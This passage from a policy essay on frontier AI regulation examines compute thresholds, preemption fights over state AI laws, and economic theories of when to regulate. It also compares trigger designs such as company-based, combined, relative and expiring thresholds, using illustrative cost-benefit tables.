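The same is true of the order that Trump signed in December 2025, which told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws. The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which concerned discrimination by AI systems and had no compute threshold. But Moses notes that the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws counts California's among its targets. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress or a court can, and as of December 2026 Congress has passed no general law preempting state regulation of AI.

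The proposals now before Congress would do much more to limit state authority than to remove thresholds. The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's plan would both override the state laws but keep much of their substance, and the Act would keep the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in October that, after safety advocates objected, the company said the wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. If supporters of preemption were motivated by dislike of compute thresholds, they would presumably be trying to get rid of them.

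Opponents of state AI laws have organized. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in commitments. The network wanted one national policy instead of separate state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed had a compute threshold, but its large fines and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models gave companies more reason to fight it. New York still enacted a version of the bill, though without the ban.

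The fight has also attracted money for the other side. Mission Local reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have provided hundreds of thousands of dollars in support for Wiener's campaign for Congress. The shared threshold has also weakened one of the best arguments for preemption, companies' complaint that they have to follow a patchwork of conflicting state rules, because the three state laws agree on which models count as frontier models.

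## When acting early beats waiting, and which designs help

A legislature considering a crude threshold must weigh the imperfect protection and new knowledge it would provide against the risks of getting stuck with a bad number and losing political support. Theories from economics and the study of technology support acting early for some rules and waiting for others.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*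 (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. The pollution is now well known, but so much else depends on cars that change is slow and expensive.

The dilemma alone does not favor either side, because early ignorance is a reason to wait and the later difficulty of making changes is a reason to act early. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that let them discover a mistake quickly and undo it easily. A duty to send an agency a report does well by this standard, but a ban on releasing a model does badly because nobody finds out what the model would have done.

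Croy objected that making later correction easy costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, the cost of monitoring air pollution was as hard to predict as the pollution itself. The objection is fair for expensive kinds of flexibility, but a review date in a statute costs almost nothing. Croy also thought that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Frontier AI was in that middle position in 2023, when lawmakers knew which dangers they wanted to measure but not how.

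Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with about forty years of regulation and found it real but often manageable. Regulators controlled the risks of nuclear power despite understanding them poorly, partly because a small number of competent organizations ran all the plants. They were late to control pollution from cars but caught up. Catching up works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Parson put AI among the harder cases because the term covers so many activities that a rule can easily miss its target.

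Rules for frontier developers are easier to enforce when officials have few organizations to watch, as with nuclear power. In 2023, only a handful of companies could train the most capable models. Oversight gets harder as better algorithms let smaller developers reach the same capabilities, which is a reason to act early.

### The option value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value, now often called option value, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry introduced the same idea separately that year. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

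Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or not, and a permanent rule would bring a net benefit of 10 if it is real and a net loss of 6 if it is not. Adopting the rule now is worth 2 on average. If a year of research would settle the question, a legislature could wait and adopt the rule only if the danger proved real, which is worth 5 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 3 more than acting now, less any harm that happens during the year.

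Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If researchers could not settle the question without the reports that the rule requires, the legislature would know no more after a year, and the option to wait would be worth nothing. The option is also worth much less if the rule is reversible. If the legislature could repeal a needless rule after the year at a total cost of 1, adopting it now would be worth 4.5, and the advantage of waiting would fall from 3 to 0.5.

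The original option value argument supported delaying development rather than regulation. In Fisher's version, someone has to decide whether to preserve a piece of land or build on it, and building cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would "generally involve some restriction of the activity". An AI developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but companies can stop filing reports as soon as a legislature repeals the duty to file. On this point, option value favors a reporting rule over waiting.

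Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analyzed both kinds of irreversibility. Companies cannot recover money spent complying with a rule that proves needless, which favors waiting, while permanent damage favors acting now. In his basic model, a government can make one permanent cut in pollution at an unrecoverable cost, and the harm from pollution changes unpredictably over time. The government should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times the level that would justify the cut in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Because γ is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty grows, more uncertainty raises the level of harm needed to justify acting.

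With a discount rate of 4 percent, no upward trend in the harm and a volatility of 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so the harm has to be twice as high. With a volatility of 40 percent, γ is about 1.37 and the harm has to be almost four times as high. Multiples this large give a legislature good reason to hesitate before making a permanent and expensive commitment. They apply much less to a cheap duty that it can repeal. Pindyck notes that governments can also begin with policies of limited scope.

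### Adding up the two sides

A simple formula can combine these considerations. Acting early wins when

T × (b − c) + L > p × D + K

The values in the table are invented, and all except T and p are in the same unit, which could be billions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Years until a validated measure arrives | 4 |
| b | Harm that the early rule averts each year | 3 |
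| c | Cost of complying with it each year | 1 |
| L | Value of what officials and researchers learn from it | 2 |
| p | Chance that the crude measure becomes locked in | 0.4 |
| D | Cost if it does | 15 |
| K | Political cost of acting early | 0 |

The left side is 4 × (3 − 1) + 2 = 10, and the right side is 0.4 × 15 + 0 = 6, so acting early beats waiting. But changing any one of three values can reverse the result.

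| Change | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | Act |
| Lock-in is likelier (p = 0.7) | 10 | 10.5 | Wait |
| The validated measure is a year away (T = 1) | 4 | 6 | Wait |
| Acting early has a political cost (K = 5) | 10 | 11 | Wait |

If only one value changes from its starting point, acting early and waiting score equally when p is about 0.67, T is 2 or K is 4. Learning matters less than its defenders might expect, since acting early still scores higher, 8 to 6, if L is zero.

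The European standards bodies' missed deadline suggests that T is more likely to be several years than one. One law after another has adopted 10^26, which suggests that p is not small, at least for the number itself. K looks fairly low for the choice of a compute threshold, because most of the opposition to SB 1047 was about its duties. The value of b is the hardest to estimate. If acting early has a 1 percent chance each year of preventing a loss of 300, b is 3. If the chance is 0.1 percent, b is 0.3, and waiting is better even without lock-in. There have been too few incidents to show which percentage is closer to the truth.

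The formula also treats b as constant. If better algorithms allow a growing number of dangerous models to fall below a fixed threshold, so that b halves each year, the rule averts about 5.6 over four years instead of 12. The left side then falls to about 3.6, and waiting becomes the better choice. The case for acting early therefore depends partly on whether officials will keep updating the threshold.

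Most importantly, the formula omits the effect an early rule may have on T. Suppose a validated rule would be worth 5 a year after costs, and the crude one 2. If reports under the crude rule helped researchers finish the better measure in three years instead of four, acting early would gain another 3, raising the left side from 10 to 13. Setting T = 3 in the formula gives 8 instead, because the formula subtracts the lost year of the crude rule but doesn't add the extra year of the better one. If complacency delayed the measure from four years to six, the public would have the crude rule instead of the better one for those two years. That would reduce the left side by 6, to 4, and make waiting the better choice.

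Companies pay the compliance costs, while the public gets most of the benefit, so two people could agree on every number in the formula and still disagree about whether that is fair.

### The same threshold with different duties

The duty attached to a threshold can change whether acting early beats waiting, even if the threshold stays the same. The invented filter flags 25 of 100 models a year, of which 8 are dangerous and 17 harmless. Suppose that for each flagged model, a report costs 0.01, a test costs 0.04, and a ban on release costs 0.3 because people lose the use of the model. Suppose also that for each dangerous model, a report averts harm of 0.125, a test followed by safeguards averts 0.375, and a ban averts 0.75. The table keeps T at 4, L at 2, p at 0.4 and K at 0, and assumes that stricter duties do more damage if they become locked in.

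| Duty for flagged models | b | c | D | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to an agency | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 1.2 | Act |
| Mandatory testing, with safeguards if needed | 3 | 1 | 15 | 10 | 6 | Act |
| Ban on release | 6 | 7.5 | 40 | −4 | 16 | Wait |
| Ban only if a model fails its tests | 6 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 8 | Act |

Of the three basic duties, the ban prevents the most harm, but it also removes 17 harmless models from use. At these prices, its yearly benefit exceeds its yearly cost only if more than 40 percent of the banned models are dangerous (0.3 divided by 0.75), and only 32 percent of the models the filter selects are. The break-even share is about 11 percent for mandatory testing and 8 percent for reporting. If tests identify all 8 dangerous models and clear 15 of the 17 harmless ones, a ban on the models that fail would cover 10 models, 80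 percent of them dangerous.

Some advocates would nevertheless start with a crude and severe rule. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) outline four options for slowing AI development. The simplest is a temporary, mandatory pause on improving the most capable models. Their preferred final rule is a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would judge, but they think it needs more preparation. They call the other options "imperfect proxies" for reducing risk and would skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

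This nearly reverses Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only cheap, reversible duties to a crude metric. The disagreement is mostly about b. In the table, the outright ban becomes the better choice once b exceeds 11, and people who fear for human survival would put it far higher. They would still need a reason to think the pause averts the harm rather than just postponing it or moving it to another country.

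A government without a statutory threshold may still impose severe restrictions. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's most powerful models, and Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported fears that this could damage the finances of the whole American AI industry. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, says the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, the realistic alternative to a crude public threshold may be an official's private judgment, which companies cannot plan for or easily challenge.

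### Triggers based on the company

Lawmakers can also make mistakes less harmful by choosing a different trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

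Proponents of basing the trigger on the company rather than the model argue that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would not have to update the trigger as often. A company-based trigger would also avoid some awkward questions about what counts as training compute. For example, a compute rule has to specify whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy, and how to treat models that keep learning after release. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another, even if both states set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

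A company-based law can cover dangers that do not come from any one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention stolen algorithms, sabotage by employees, and many small models working together. The developer could report regularly on everything it is building, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Such a law could have covered all of Anthropic's 2026 models, including those below 10^26 operations.

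Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument also reveals a problem with waiting for a validated measure of danger to use as the trigger. If a law applied only once a developer found a dangerous capability, the developer would have a reason not to look for one. A more accurate test would not remove that incentive. A trigger based on spending removes it because the developer has the same duties whatever its tests find. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think lawmakers might cautiously add a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities.

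A company could try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. Their definition of the research that counts toward the limit leaves more room for dispute, because it refers to models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

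The more serious weakness is that a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this for systems behind the frontier. Spending is a good way to choose which companies should send reports, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which models are safe, because it measures danger no better than compute does.

### Anthropic's combined trigger

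*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a trigger that combines compute and company size. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The combination allows a lower compute threshold without burdening startups. A company that spends $20 million on a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations would be exempt if it had little revenue and a modest research budget. A large company that trained an efficient model with the same compute would be covered, even though the model would fall below California's threshold. In August, after critics alleged regulatory capture, Amodei said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants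 a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he cited exemptions based on revenue or spending.

A developer has to meet both conditions, so the trigger misses a dangerous model if its developer fails to meet even one of them. The small company above would be exempt even if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic recognizes that dangerous models may need less compute over time and suggests adding a capability threshold later, but such a threshold could discourage testing. The revenue limit would rise automatically with inflation, while changes to the compute limit would depend on an agency's yearly review.

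Anthropic's framework also takes most of its definition of a critical safety incident from California's SB 53, including the rule that a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. The framework came out a month before the Hugging Face break-in, but a legislature that copied that definition now would repeat California's mistake. The lower compute threshold would not help, because the developers it covers would still not have to report a loss of control that hurt no one.

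The framework is more careful about stricter duties. Developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. Anthropic also lists several ways an agency could be allowed to block unsafe models. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court, with faster procedures for imminent catastrophic risks. Another would let it act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own judgment of the danger. Legislators could begin with lighter powers and add others as evaluation improves. These limits make a wrongful ban less likely, but the second option could leave the agency unable to act on a danger that the evaluator had missed.

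### Triggers that move with the frontier

A threshold can also be set relative to the largest model so far. In an example from Kumar and Manning, a regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, requires extra reporting on any new model that uses at least a tenth as many operations. If the largest model took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If developers later reached 5 × 10^27, it would rise to 5 × 10^26 without a new law.

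This keeps the number of covered models manageable, but the rule would not cover a new model that could help design a pathogen once the largest models used far more compute than it did. The rule also requires officials to know how much compute the largest model used, which companies often keep secret, so a developer's duties could depend on a figure that only its rival knows.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance instead of compute. Their definition covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but nobody could apply it until the model was ready to test. The number of models it covers also depends on the pace of progress. Many qualify when scores rise quickly, because last year's best score is then far below this year's, but very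 few do when progress slows and the two scores are close. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a specialized model could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests.

### Designation, review and expiry

A power to designate models below the threshold, like the European Commission's, works only if officials know those models exist. They may hear about small models from a large company that already reports to them, but probably not about those from an unknown developer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce the burden of flagging harmless models.

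Both powers give officials considerable discretion. Parson argues that governments regulating under deep uncertainty need to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the rules, and should let technical experts decide more of what the rules cover. He admits that this takes some authority away from elected legislators. Court review and published reasons can limit the damage, but they also slow decisions.

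A review date is easier to adopt but has less effect. Anthropic wants an agency to review its criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. A review helps most if the reviewers can move the threshold in either direction, which neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would let them do.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators because the rule ends unless they renew it. In the formula, this reduces p, the chance of lock-in. If p were 0.7, waiting would be slightly better than acting early. An expiry date that reduced p to 0.3 would cut the right side from 10.5 to 4.5, and acting early would be clearly better.

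But expiry dates can fail in two ways. A useful AI rule could disappear because legislators are deadlocked. Congress let the 1994 federal assault weapons ban expire as scheduled in 2004. Legislators could also renew a rule without much thought. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 expiring provisions of the Patriot Act, an antiterrorism law.

A legislature could avoid some of this by letting the threshold expire while keeping the reporting duty in force. Companies that already report would continue to do so, and an agency would have to justify the old threshold or adopt a new one by a fixed date. President Biden's executive order came close to this design with its provisional 10^26 threshold, but it set no date by which the Secretary of Commerce had to replace that number.
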